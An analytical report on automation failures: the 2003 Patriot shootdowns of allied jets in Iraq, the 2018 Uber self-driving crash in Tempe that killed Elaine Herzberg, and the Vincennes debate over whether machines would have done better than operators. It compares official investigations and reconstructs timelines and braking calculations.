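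The board thought that a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. The Cove reports that the other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF, which supports the board's view. A crew that knew two friendly aircraft were returning together might have questioned why the system had classified one of them as a missile.

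The isolated crew's training also gave it little reason to hesitate. Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, a habit that Hawley regards as central to both shootdowns. The training focused on generic threats and taught crews little about the threats specific to Iraq or how to spot a false alarm.

This training mattered because, in the board's view, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. That is plausible because the start of the descent had triggered the missile label, and an aircraft approaching a runway later levels off and turns, unlike a missile diving at a radar. But the published summary contains no track data or simulation to show whether the label would have changed within the minute the crew had to decide.

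The remaining factors were in the planning of the air campaign. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, but the planners had written those procedures without considering where the Patriot batteries were or what areas their missiles could cover. If they had, the Tornado might have returned by another route. A procedure also existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but it could help only a crew that knew about the failure, and the board considered the written instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

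The senior RAF commander who reviewed the findings also recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure set off a cockpit warning. With either measure, Main and Williams would probably have learned of the fault in time to act on it.

### Where the British and American findings differ

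US Central Command, which ran the war, announced its own conclusions on 14 May 2004, as reported in American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found that a transponder failure had caused the Patriot system to misidentify the Tornado, and that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence, following their procedures and rules of engagement. Investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

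The two countries shared information during their inquiries and agreed on the events, but they differed over what counted as a cause. Both found that the Tornado had given no IFF reply and that the Patriot crew had obeyed their rules. Central Command traced the misidentification to the aircraft, while the RAF board thought the Patriot's criteria, rules, training and communications had also contributed.

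The British explanation is better because the transponder alone cannot account for the accident. A broken transponder would only have left the aircraft unidentified. The Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile because the system's criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet. By the British board's own finding, however, a working transponder would have saved the aircraft even with those criteria. The comparison with the American explanation calls for some caution, since Central Command's press release is much less detailed than the British summary and the underlying investigation may have gone further.

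Central Command treated the crew's compliance with the rules as settling the question of fault. The British board agreed that the crew had complied, but listed those rules among the contributory factors. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, took the same view as the board, telling Parliament that "no single cause was to blame", according to The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004).

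A British coroner was blunter, calling Williams's death "entirely avoidable", according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). An official table held by the UK Parliament shows that the two-day inquest in October 2006 ended in narrative verdicts, which describe how someone died without assigning the death to a category. The same table records "unlawful killing" for two British soldiers who died on 23 March 2003, so a harsher verdict was available.

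### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar, according to the Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt. A defence official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) explained that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

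Later accounts are imprecise about the details. *Machine Failing* and *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automated air defences, both date the incident to 25 March, the day Central Command announced it. Both also state that the pilot destroyed the whole battery.

In this incident the pilot identified the target and fired the weapon. The Defense Science Board states that he, or his side, believed the battery was an enemy surface-to-air missile system. Philip Coyle, who had run the Pentagon's weapons testing in the 1990s, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking him but didn't know it was a Patriot. Coyle added that the pilot had done the right thing.

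It is less clear how the Patriot crew or their computer had identified the F-16. The Los Angeles Times reported that the battery had locked on "in preparation for firing a missile". Central Command said only that the radar had locked on, and there is no published finding on how the system had classified the jet. CNAS cites the incident as a near miss that suggests the conditions behind the Tornado's loss could have recurred. That may be true, but a radar lock is weak evidence for it, because Patriots often locked on to friendly aircraft. Benjamin Lambeth, in a passage quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, describes allied crews dropping chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvring hard and calling airborne controllers to get a Patriot to break its lock.

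These frequent locks put pilots in much the same position as the Patriot crews. A pilot who saw the warning had seconds to decide whether the radar was friendly, and doing nothing was usually safe. The F-16 pilot also had recent reason to worry, since a Patriot had killed two allied airmen the day before. The only real anti-radiation missile that flew towards a Patriot in these three incidents was American.

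### The F/A-18 and the reported ballistic missile

On the night of 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were passing near Karbala, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Patriot batteries had moved into central Iraq to protect American ground troops, who were under explicit threat of chemical attack. Two of the newer PAC-3 interceptors, which destroy a target by hitting it, struck the aircraft of Lieutenant Nathan White, who was 30.

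NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's summary of its investigation. Two batteries told a command centre that they had detected an incoming Iraqi missile. The centre believed it had to act quickly and ordered the threatened battery to "launch status", and two interceptors launched. Soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but Central Command did not specify how, or explain why the batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile. Another press report on the summary, in the AI Incident Database, adds that the centre had wrongly designated the jet's flight path as a missile track.

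That official account establishes who reported the missile and who gave the order, but not whether a person or the system fired, or what the batteries had seen. Two later accounts by people close to the inquiries address both questions, and they agree on the first but not the second.

According to Hawley, commanders ordered Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders what Hawley calls a "second look". On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's control centre, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either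 did not know that a ready launcher could fire automatically or forgot it under pressure.

The second account comes from CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy. It cites a 2005 study by its analyst Larry Lewis, who had also briefed the Defense Science Board's task force on Patriot's performance. In this version, an E-3 airborne radar plane was tracking the two F/A-18s and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but as unknowns, and it did not connect its tracks with the E-3's. It then misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area it was defending. An operator ordered the firing units into "operate mode", and the system engaged automatically a few seconds later.

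| | Central Command's summary | Hawley | CNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object on the screen | The jet, which two batteries reported as a missile | A missile that did not exist | The leading jet, with a missile label |
| Order given | "Launch status" | Launchers to ready | Firing units to "operate mode" |
| Who or what fired | Not specified | The system, in automatic mode | The system, a few seconds after the order |
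| Conduct of the crew | Violated procedures for obtaining launch status | Did what their training had taught them | Did not examine the track before the order |

Hawley and CNA both describe, in different terms, an order that changed the launchers' status, followed by a launch that no person separately commanded. Their agreement makes automatic firing close to certain, even though the parts of the published summary quoted in the press do not mention the firing mode. CNAS gives the same account, but it relies partly on correspondence with Hawley and should not count as a third independent source.

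Without the standby rule, a launcher in automatic mode would have fired at the supposed missile with no order, so the rule did not cause the shootdown. The rule put a human decision back into the sequence, but the person who made it thought he was only choosing whether to get ready. He did not realise that this was the last decision before firing, because of how the batteries were set by then.

According to Hawley, an Army board later recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Central Command had instead criticized the steps before the launch. Hawley calls the board's reasoning hindsight bias, and the timing gives him some support. According to White's father, who had the details from Navy officials, White radioed that he could see two missiles launching, and they destroyed his aircraft less than ten seconds later.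 If that is right, the director would have had about ten seconds to notice a launch he had not expected, work out that the target was false and abort the interceptors. The figure is second-hand, though, and White may not have seen the missiles at the moment they left the ground.

### Two explanations of the false missile track

Accounts differ on what the batteries had detected. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. He writes that there was no ballistic missile, so when the interceptor switched on its own seeker near the predicted meeting point, it found nothing there and picked up the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. In CNA's account, the system had detected a real aircraft, misidentified it, and aimed the interceptor at it.

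Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had exposed Patriot's poor record in the 1991 Gulf War, suggested how interference between batteries might have produced a false track. Each battery located objects from the echoes of its own radar beam. Batteries close together could have mistaken one another's signals for echoes and registered targets where nothing was flying. The software might then have matched those targets with real aircraft nearby. John Pike, director of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together.

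Postol, who had no access to the classified investigation, inferred that interference was part of the explanation for both shootdowns. The Tornado shootdown can be explained without it, because the RAF board had already shown that the aircraft's real flight path met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. *Machine Failing* accepts "ghost tracks" as an explanation for the F/A-18 but not for the Tornado or the F-16. This account fits the evidence better.

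Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery during the war, gave independent evidence in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) that crews saw false missiles on their screens. He said that some did not exist and that others were American aircraft the system had labelled as ballistic missiles. His account makes both explanations of White's death plausible but does not favour either.

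The two accounts may also be closer than they look. According to *Machine Failing*, ghost tracks arose when neighbouring radars followed the same aircraft and their pulses combined into a false missile trajectory. If that happened near Karbala, the missile was imaginary, as Hawley holds, but White's jet gave rise to it. That might be what CNA and Central Command mean when they write that the batteries misidentified the jet. The accounts would still differ on the interceptors' flight. Postol said that the missiles in both shootdowns had made large corrections to reach the aircraft. If so, they were not heading for the jets at launch, which supports Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown. The official wording supports CNA's, and no published record of the interceptors' path settles the question.

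The safeguards that could have prevented the death depend on whether Patriot mislabeled a real jet or tracked a phantom. If it mislabeled a real jet, a working IFF exchange, or a link to the E-3 that had already identified the jet as friendly, should have corrected the error. A phantom has no transponder, so an IFF challenge would have gone unanswered, as it would with a real ballistic missile. In that case, preventing the death would have required better radar processing, knowledge that friendly aircraft were near the line of fire, or a person who looked at the track before giving the order. CNA reports that the operator had not been monitoring the available information, including what would have identified the jets as friendly.

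### What the Defense Science Board concluded

The Defense Science Board's task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004. Most of what it wrote is classified. The public summary, released in January 2005, does not analyse the incidents one by one. The task force warned that they involved complex chains of events and that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Within those limits, it identified three shortfalls.

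The first was IFF. The Board wrote that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" and that this was no surprise, because the same thing had happened in many training exercises. It was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. Central Command's press release on the Tornado had blamed one aircraft's transponder. Eight months later, the Pentagon's own advisers were describing a much broader weakness in the whole system of identification. The summary gives no failure rates, so it is impossible to tell how often Mode 4 failed or whether the fault usually lay in the aircraft, the battery or the codes.

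A Patriot system had also targeted friendly aircraft "on two occasions" during a field evaluation in March 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. *Machine Failing* quotes Scharre as writing that operational testing had revealed the risk of a Patriot mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in operators' training.

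The second shortfall was in what the Board called situational awareness, a shared and current picture of who was in the sky. The Board found that the communication links and the means of matching tracks between Patriot, Aegis ships and airborne radar planes were "simply not there", although people tended to assume that these systems routinely exchanged data and matched tracks. A battery could be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak.

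Both shootdowns support this, but in different ways. The battery that shot down the Tornado lacked the radios to receive a wider air picture. Near Karbala, according to CNA, the E-3 was already reporting the jets as friendly over the network, but Patriot did not attach that report to its own track. Supplying the missing radios would have solved the first problem but not the second.

The third shortfall was in Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. The firing protocol was "largely automatic", and operators had learned to trust the software. The Board thought this design suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which a few Iraqi missiles flew among tens of thousands of friendly sorties. It wanted the Army to change the software, displays and training to give operators more oversight and control of a battery's main actions.

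This finding fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director thought the system would wait before firing, and a protocol that required a separate human command to fire would have made it wait. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already controlled the firing command, and they gave it because they accepted the software's label. More control would have helped them only if they had also had a reason to doubt that label, such as a fuller picture of the airspace or practice with false alarms.

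Raytheon, which built Patriot, answered questions about the shootdowns by citing the Board. Its spokesman told MIT Technology Review that two of the main shortfalls went beyond Patriot and concerned identification and awareness in general. The Board had written that, but it had also named a third, which was in Patriot's own software and displays.

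## The Uber crash of 2018: why a detected pedestrian produced no braking

In Tempe, Uber's software gave a pedestrian several wrong labels in under five seconds and did not brake for her under any of them. The system reported no sensor faults during the trip. It tracked her from the first detection until the car hit her, but it never predicted that she would walk across the car's path.

The pedestrian was Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. Shortly before 10 p.m. she pushed a bicycle from the landscaped median of Mill Avenue across the northbound side, from left to right as seen from the car. The nearest crosswalk was about 116 metres further on. Brick paving on the median looked like a path to the road, although signs prohibited pedestrians from crossing there. She crossed the beginnings of two left-turn lanes and the left through lane, then entered the right through lane, where the car was approaching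 at almost 45 miles per hour. The safety operator was looking down until about a second before the impact.

### What the software recorded

The NTSB reconstructed the sequence of events from Uber's data and a playback of the sensor output. Its *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study from the same investigation, contains an earlier version of the timeline. "Other" means an unknown object, and "left lane" means the through lane next to the car's own.

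| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Software's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle (radar) | none | estimates the object's speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other (lidar) | stationary | treats it as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the left lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane | none |
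| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path | plans to steer round it to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | along the car's own lane | recognises an emergency and withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | along the car's own lane | sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | not given | not given | hands over control as the operator turns the wheel |

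Volvo's own recorders confirm the car's speed and movement, but the labels and predictions rest on Uber's records alone.

The car slowed for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg. At 3.6 seconds before impact, the software had planned to slow down for the turn.

The radar detected the woman and estimated her speed. Four tenths of a second later the lidar detected her too, but the software lost the radar's estimate because it treated her as a new object with no tracking history or known velocity.

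The steering plan at 1.5 seconds made sense only for a stationary object. Herzberg was walking to the right, so passing her on the right would have taken the car towards where she was heading. Within 0.3 seconds the plan had become impossible.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact because the pedestrian was already in the car's path. It still had not predicted her movement correctly, since by then it had classified her as a bicycle and expected her to travel along the car's own lane.

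### Why the software never predicted a crossing

The NTSB gives no specific reason for the changing labels. Darkness may have contributed, because cameras, unlike lidar and radar, need light. Herzberg becomes visible in Uber's forward camera recordings only about two seconds before impact. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) suggested in *Reality check* (2018) that better lighting might have helped the cameras confirm that she was a pedestrian.

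The lidar kept measuring the pedestrian's position as her label changed, but the changes were dangerous because Uber's software predicted an object's path partly from its label. The software assigned a bicycle in a traffic lane, like a vehicle, the goal of continuing along that lane. It also used the object's earlier positions to predict its path, but it stopped using them whenever the label changed.

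Herzberg entered the left lane about 3.9 seconds before impact and the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before. The left lane was 4.1 metres wide, so she was walking at about 1.7 metres per second. If her pace was steady, she was about 1.9 metres from the edge of the car's lane when the label changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact. One second earlier she had been about 3.6 metres from it.

| | Position one second earlier | Position now | Estimated sideways speed | Predicted position when the car arrives |
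|---|---|---|---|---|
| History kept | 3.6 m outside the car's lane | 1.9 m outside | 1.7 m/s towards the lane | 2.5 m inside the lane |
| History discarded | unknown | 1.9 m outside | none available, treated as zero | 1.9 m outside the lane |

The software could have used the pedestrian's two positions to work out that she would be in front of the car in 2.6 seconds. But it used only the latest one, which gave it no movement to project, so it predicted that she would stay in the next lane, out of the car's path. A new label a moment later would make her look stationary again, however steadily she walked.

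The IEEE Spectrum article *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* puts much of the blame on this loss of history. The timeline only partly supports that, because the label stayed at "bicycle" between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact. The software could use a full second of positions, during which Herzberg walked about 1.7 metres sideways, yet it kept predicting a bicycle travelling up the left lane. The NTSB does not describe how the software weighed an object's movements against the object's presumed goal, but the goal evidently counted for more in that second.

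Earlier, from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, the software continuously classified her as "other". It treated objects in this class as stationary, so a longer tracking record would not have helped then either.

The software was also designed so that it could give a pedestrian near a crosswalk the goal of crossing, but gave no goal to a pedestrian anywhere else. It could still use such a person's observed speed and direction to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept detecting them and kept the label "pedestrian", which it never gave Herzberg.

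Uber's software could probably classify people as pedestrians away from crosswalks, although IEEE Spectrum states that it could not. The NTSB's final report states that the system could identify pedestrians but lacked a goal of jaywalking for them. Both that report and the NTSB's technical study also describe how the system predicted the paths of pedestrians outside crosswalks, and those rules would have had no use if it could not label anyone a pedestrian there. Both documents can still be read as supporting IEEE Spectrum's claim, because they attribute the missing label to the fact that the victim was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

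People crossing between junctions were a foreseeable hazard. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and its training course included motorised dummies that simulated them.

Changing any one of the three design choices might not have been enough. If Uber had only added crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians, the change would not have applied to an object labelled "bicycle". If it had only kept the history, the software might still have predicted that the bicycle would follow its lane, as it did during the steady second. To predict Herzberg's path, the software needed either to label her correctly or to let her observed movement outweigh a wrong label.

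*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives a common diagnosis, that the prediction failed because the system did not assign the pedestrian a single consistent class. A consistent class would have preserved her tracking history, but the system would still have predicted that she would stay in the wrong lane if it had always classed her as a bicycle, or that she would stay still if it had always classed her as "other".

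Label drift still occurs in at least some research systems. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside lidar system that labelled 47 of 48 tracked objects correctly, judged by the label each held for most of its track. Individual labels still changed as the lidar's estimate of an object's size grew. The one error was a cyclist riding straight at the sensor, who looked as narrow as a pedestrian. The study proposes adding memory, so that the software would favour the class that was most probable across an object's whole history. In Tempe, that would have steadied the label on a wrong class, because "pedestrian" never appeared in the history.

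### The last 1.2 seconds

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required the car to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, or required the braking to build up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Engineers call this rate of build-up jerk.

The jerk limit was important, though accounts of the crash give it little attention. It meant the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted braking, but the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

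By then the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 miles per hour. Braking within Uber's limits, it needed about 40 metres to stop from that speed. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the last moment to begin such a stop was a little over two seconds before impact. A correct prediction at 2.5 seconds, when the system had just settled on the label "bicycle", would have come barely in time.

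Instead, the software began the one-second pause of action suppression. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software did not signal that the pause had started. IEEE Spectrum describes the alert as coming at the same time as the suppression, whereas the NTSB's final report places it at the end, 0.2 seconds before impact. That was too late to be of use, since IIHS puts a driver's best reaction time at about one second.

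When the pause ended, the software applied its other emergency rule, which allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the software sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Because of a slight communication delay, it is unclear whether the slowdown began before the operator turned the wheel. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software's rule against braking merely to soften an impact made almost no difference by the time it was applied. The pause had left only 0.2 seconds, in which the brakes, under the jerk limit, would have slowed the car by well under one mile per hour. The rule would have mattered at the start of the emergency.

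Removing the pause alone would not have produced hard braking either. With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software could not avoid the collision within its limits, so under the other rule it would have gone straight to the alert and the gradual slowdown. The operator would have heard the alert a second sooner, which might have helped only if she had reacted at once.

If Uber had changed both rules but kept its braking limits, the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 miles per hour instead of 39, assuming braking began 1.2 seconds before impact. After the crash Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With that change as well, the same calculation gives an impact speed in the low twenties. The car could brake harder than the software allowed. Tempe police found that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road, and at that rate it would have needed about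 21 metres to stop, nearly the whole distance left. Braking force takes a moment to build up, so the car would probably still have reached her position, though far more slowly.

The NTSB accepted that a short pause could be reasonable in a system still under development, because designers expect such a system to raise false alarms. It objected more strongly to combining the pause with not braking once a crash had become unavoidable. That objection is right on the arithmetic, but it should also cover the jerk limit.

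### Why the first official account was different

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018 relayed Uber's statement that emergency braking manoeuvres were "not enabled" under computer control, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. It added that the system was not designed to alert the operator. IIHS drew on this account when it reported in August that the car could detect a conflict but was not programmed to brake or give a warning. David Zuby, its chief research officer, found it "chilling" that Uber's engineers had disabled the system's ability to avoid a life-or-death situation.

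| | Preliminary report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | about 6 seconds before impact | 5.6 seconds |
| Order of labels | unknown object, vehicle, bicycle | vehicle (radar), then other, vehicle and bicycle (lidar) |
| Emergency recognised | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds |
| Deceleration that counts as an emergency | above 6.5 m/s² | above 7 m/s², or jerk above 5 m/s³ |
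| Hard braking by the software | not enabled | permitted up to the limits, after a pause, if it can prevent the collision |
| Alert to the operator | none in the design | sounds with the gradual slowdown |

Most of these differences are small. Apart from the brief radar detection at the start, the labels appear in the same order, and the times differ by a few tenths of a second. The only substantial conflict is over braking and alerts.

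"Not enabled" is accurate for braking beyond the software's limits, which this situation required, but misleading as a description of everything the car could do. According to the final report, the software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, which is above the preliminary report's threshold for an emergency. The NTSB does not explain that discrepancy. The statement about alerts was nearly true in practice, because the car gave no alert when the emergency began and the later one came too late.

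The final account is more reliable. The preliminary report was subject to correction, and its claim about emergency braking was Uber's own description. The investigators later examined the braking rules in detail and checked them against the recorded sequence. Zuby's charge was therefore too broad for Uber's software, which retained a limited ability to brake in an emergency. The charge fits the car's other braking system much better, because Uber had switched that system off completely.

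### What Volvo's own brakes might have done

The Volvo XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, a system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of a collision ahead, and brake if the driver did not respond. It worked when a person drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's software took control.

Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for this. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies, so they might have interfered with each other. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize braking commands if both systems sent them. Uber had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. Its engineers had moved their radars to another frequency and worked out an order of priority with Volvo, and both systems ran together.

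Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done in Tempe, using the car's known position and speed and 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle based on the video. The simulated system detected her on a collision path at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Sometimes slowing down was enough to avoid her, because it gave her time to walk clear.

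Volvo's City Safety system would have started to brake only 0.2 seconds, or about four metres of travel, before Uber's software recognised the emergency. It mattered much more that Volvo's system would have used the remaining time to brake. So it is hard to argue that the crash was inevitable by then, even if the car could no longer have stopped within Uber's braking limits.

The figure of 17 in 20 is probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. If Volvo's camera had taken as long to detect her in the dark as Uber's recordings suggest, the warning at 2.5 seconds would have come later. The results are also hard to reconcile with the limits the NTSB gives for City Safety. The system could respond to pedestrians at speeds up to 43 miles per hour and reduce the car's speed by at most 28,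 or 30 for a cyclist. The car was traveling slightly faster than 43 when the simulated braking began, so slowing to below 10 required a reduction of over 33, though some of that could have come from the slowdown already planned for the turn.

Tests on real cars support the general finding without confirming the number:

| Tester | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS | an XC90 approaching a pedestrian target at 35 mph | proved "extremely capable" of avoiding it |
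| Euro NCAP, a European crash-test programme | a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology | avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph |
| Thatcham Research, a British test centre | a 2017 XC90 at the crash speed, with a dummy pushing a bicycle | avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the impact speed |

The Thatcham test is the most relevant, because the other two used lower speeds and a simpler target. But it was run on a closed course, and the published summary omits the number of runs and how many ended in a collision. Together, the tests and the simulation make it very likely that City Safety would have reduced the force of the impact, and fairly likely that it would have prevented the collision.

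A demonstration by Mobileye, a competitor that makes driver-assistance technology, is less informative because it tested detection, which was not the step that failed in Uber's car. Mobileye ran its software on the police video of the crash as it played on a television monitor. According to Mobileye's *When it comes to AV safety experience counts*, the software clearly detected Herzberg about one second before impact, despite the poor picture. Uber's sensors had already detected her more than four seconds before that.

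### Uber's re-run with revised software

At the NTSB's request, Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The new version detected Herzberg and correctly classified her as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began controlled braking more than four seconds before that time, early enough that the car would not have hit her.

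The result is good evidence that the sensors had gathered enough information in time. The original software also had lidar data on the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, but classified her as "other". The revised version recognised her without a better sensor.

The re-run is weaker evidence about which design choice had caused the failure, because it tested all of Uber's changes together. Among other changes, the software now kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It also no longer paused before emergency braking, and it would brake even when it could only reduce the force of a collision.

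The improved classification makes it even harder to separate the effects of the changes. Because the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian early and braked gently, the re-run did not show how it would have responded to a person it kept mislabelling, or to an emergency it recognised only 1.2 seconds ahead. A more useful test would have fed the original sequence of wrong labels into the new prediction software to see whether her movement alone would now make the car brake. Uber also ran the test itself, about six months after the crash and on the case its engineers had been studying, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar case.

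## The view that operators erred and machines would have done better

The simplest explanation of the three disasters is that people made mistakes where a machine had, or could have had, the right answer. The best evidence comes from the Vincennes, the cruiser that shot down Iran Air 655. Its computers held the airliner's correct transponder code, speed and altitude throughout the flight, while men in the same room reported that it was an F-14 and then that it was diving. The Uber crash in Tempe seems to be another case, since the person assigned to watch the road was not watching it.

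Rear Admiral Fogarty came close to stating this view. In the Department of Defense report he called Aegis's performance excellent and wrote that it "functioned as designed". He added that Captain Rogers might not have fired if he had taken his information from the system alone.

### The verdict on Aegis

Fogarty's praise applied to the data Aegis produced more than to the way the crew received them. His inquiry cleared the system but recommended changing two features closely tied to the crew's mistakes. The large screens in front of the captain could not show an aircraft's altitude in real time, and Fogarty asked the Navy to reconsider that design. He also asked for a setting that would make the IFF gate follow whatever aircraft an operator had selected. Without one, a stray military code had probably reached the identification supervisor's readout.

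Admiral Crowe wanted further work on the displays. He and Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, had visited a mock-up of the system and thought a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest.

The displays made the error easier to make, but a glance at the console would have revealed it. General Crist pointed out that the captain's air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on the console directly in front of him. The adviser relied instead on the petty officers' reports and testified that he "had no reason to doubt them". Rogers did not normally use his own readout either, because he thought his operators were better trained to read it.

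Crowe and Fogarty disagreed about whether the errors mattered. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe told reporters that the mistakes, even taken together, did not change the picture decisively. He thought accurate reports would not have removed the captain's real problems. The ship was in a gun battle, and an unidentified aircraft had left a military airfield and was flying straight at it, ignoring warnings and giving off no emissions that would have identified it. The captain also had very little time.

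In Crowe's view, a civil code would not have proved that the aircraft was civilian, because an attacker could send one as camouflage. Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships on 18 April 1988 had sent no code. Knowing that the aircraft was inside an air corridor would not have helped much either, since corridors covered more than half of the Gulf.

Crowe's defence of the crew weakens the argument that a machine would have done better. The computers' data could have prevented the shootdown only if the crew's errors contributed to it, so if Crowe was right, better use of the computers would probably not have saved the airliner.

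Fogarty's position is more convincing on altitude. He considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft meant no harm. Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles for lack of confirmation, and he might have waited again if he had heard that the aircraft was climbing. But Fogarty also wrote that commanders could not disregard an aircraft merely because it sent a civil code and flew along an airway, since it might be on a suicide mission. The evidence supports little more than Fogarty's statement that Rogers "might not have engaged".

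When parts of Fogarty's findings leaked, Time magazine reported speculation in Washington that the Navy was blaming human error to head off criticism of Aegis, on which the defence of 14 carrier groups depended. The Navy had that motive, but this does not show that the recorded data were wrong, and testimony from the USS Sides supports the data.

### The verdicts on individuals

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy and recommended no discipline. Crist agreed about the captain but issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser for failing to make sure his reports were accurate. The letter was "non-punitive", a private document that was meant to instruct him and would not go in his record.

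Crowe advised withdrawing the letter. He did not think the adviser's conduct was culpable, and he argued that the letter could hardly stay private after so much publicity. Carlucci withdrew it. Crowe wrote that Rogers "did what his nation expected of him".

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also escaped punishment, as the American Forces Press Service reported.

The Uber operator, Rafaela Vasquez, fared worse. The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It ruled out fatigue, impairment and inexperience, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or soften the impact. In 2020 an Arizona grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment,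 and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB does not assign blame, so its finding is not a finding of guilt, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. The same statement of probable cause lists contributing factors, including Uber's weak assessment of risks and its poor oversight of operators. The agency also described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation, which raises the question of whether people can reliably do the task Uber gave her.

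The Uber crash in Tempe supports only half of this view, because the operator erred but the automated system, which was driving, failed too. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have helped. The only machine that might have done better was Volvo's own braking system, which Uber had switched off.

### Arkin's argument from the Vincennes

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to build a general case on the Vincennes. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argued that armed robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do, though not perfectly. In The World (2013), he set out his two starting assumptions, that war is inevitable and that autonomous systems will eventually fight in it. If both are true, the useful question is how to make those systems kill fewer civilians.

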